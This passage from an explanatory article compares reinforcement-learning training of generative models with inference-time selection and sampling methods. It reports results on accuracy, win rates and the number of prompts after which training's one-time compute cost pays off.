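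$$\kappa = \frac{0.77 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.45,$$

where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The annotators did not rate any guided solutions, so their ratings confirm that training made the solutions more engaging, but not that it did this better than guidance.

### Comparisons that count the cost

Shen and colleagues did not give training and guidance equal computing budgets. Training uses a fixed amount of computation once, while guidance adds computation to every response. Several other studies have compared trained models with untrained ones that can generate more candidates or search among them.

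*From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after reinforcement learning on MATH500, using 24 decoding settings and giving both models the same number of attempts at each problem. With up to four attempts, the trained model solved more problems under every setting. The untrained model matched or beat it under two settings with eight attempts, and under 13 settings with 16 attempts. Because a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct, the result assumes a scorer that always recognises a right answer.

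Search can also help without any scorer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) samples from a base model in proportion to $p(y \mid x)^\alpha$, which favours responses to which the model already assigns high probability. If two solutions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, setting $\alpha = 4$ raises the first to about 0.84. The paper reports single-answer results on reasoning tasks that match and sometimes exceed those of reinforcement learning, although each answer takes more computation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proposes a version that needs less computation and matched or beat GRPO in several tests of mathematics, coding and science.

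Other results favour training, even on checkable tasks. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that, when a model writes programs that draw pictures, best-of-$N$ would need about a million samples to match 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The estimate is extrapolated from fitted curves, but it suggests that sampling is not a practical substitute for training on this task.

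In Bhatnagar's experiment, the advantage of training over selection depended on the prompt. Most prompts specified only properties such as the number or colour of objects, and for these the best of 16 images from the untrained model was about as good as one image from the trained model. The other fifth specified positions, such as one object to the left of another. For these, people found a correct image among eight from the untrained model on only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct on 92%. A program can check both kinds of request, so checkability doesn't explain the difference. Selection works only if the untrained model produces good answers often enough for one to appear among the samples.

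For subjective preferences, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) reports that selection raised the win rate from 62.9% with one sample to 73.5% with 64, close to that of a DPO model. The researchers caution that the comparison is unfair on two of their three datasets because the DPO model had trained on them. Still, selection can evidently help a lot with subjective objectives if the developer has enough compute to generate the samples.

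Whether that cost is worthwhile depends on how heavily people will use the model. Training pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{extra cost of selection per prompt}}$$

prompts. Bhatnagar estimates that 1,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning would pay off after about 134,000 prompts, compared with generating 16 images for each. This corresponds to a saving of about 27 GPU-seconds per prompt. The extra cost should include the scorer as well as the additional candidates, which *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* points out that existing comparisons rarely do. By the same formula, a school that asks its tutor a few thousand questions a year might do better with guidance, even for an objective that training improves more.
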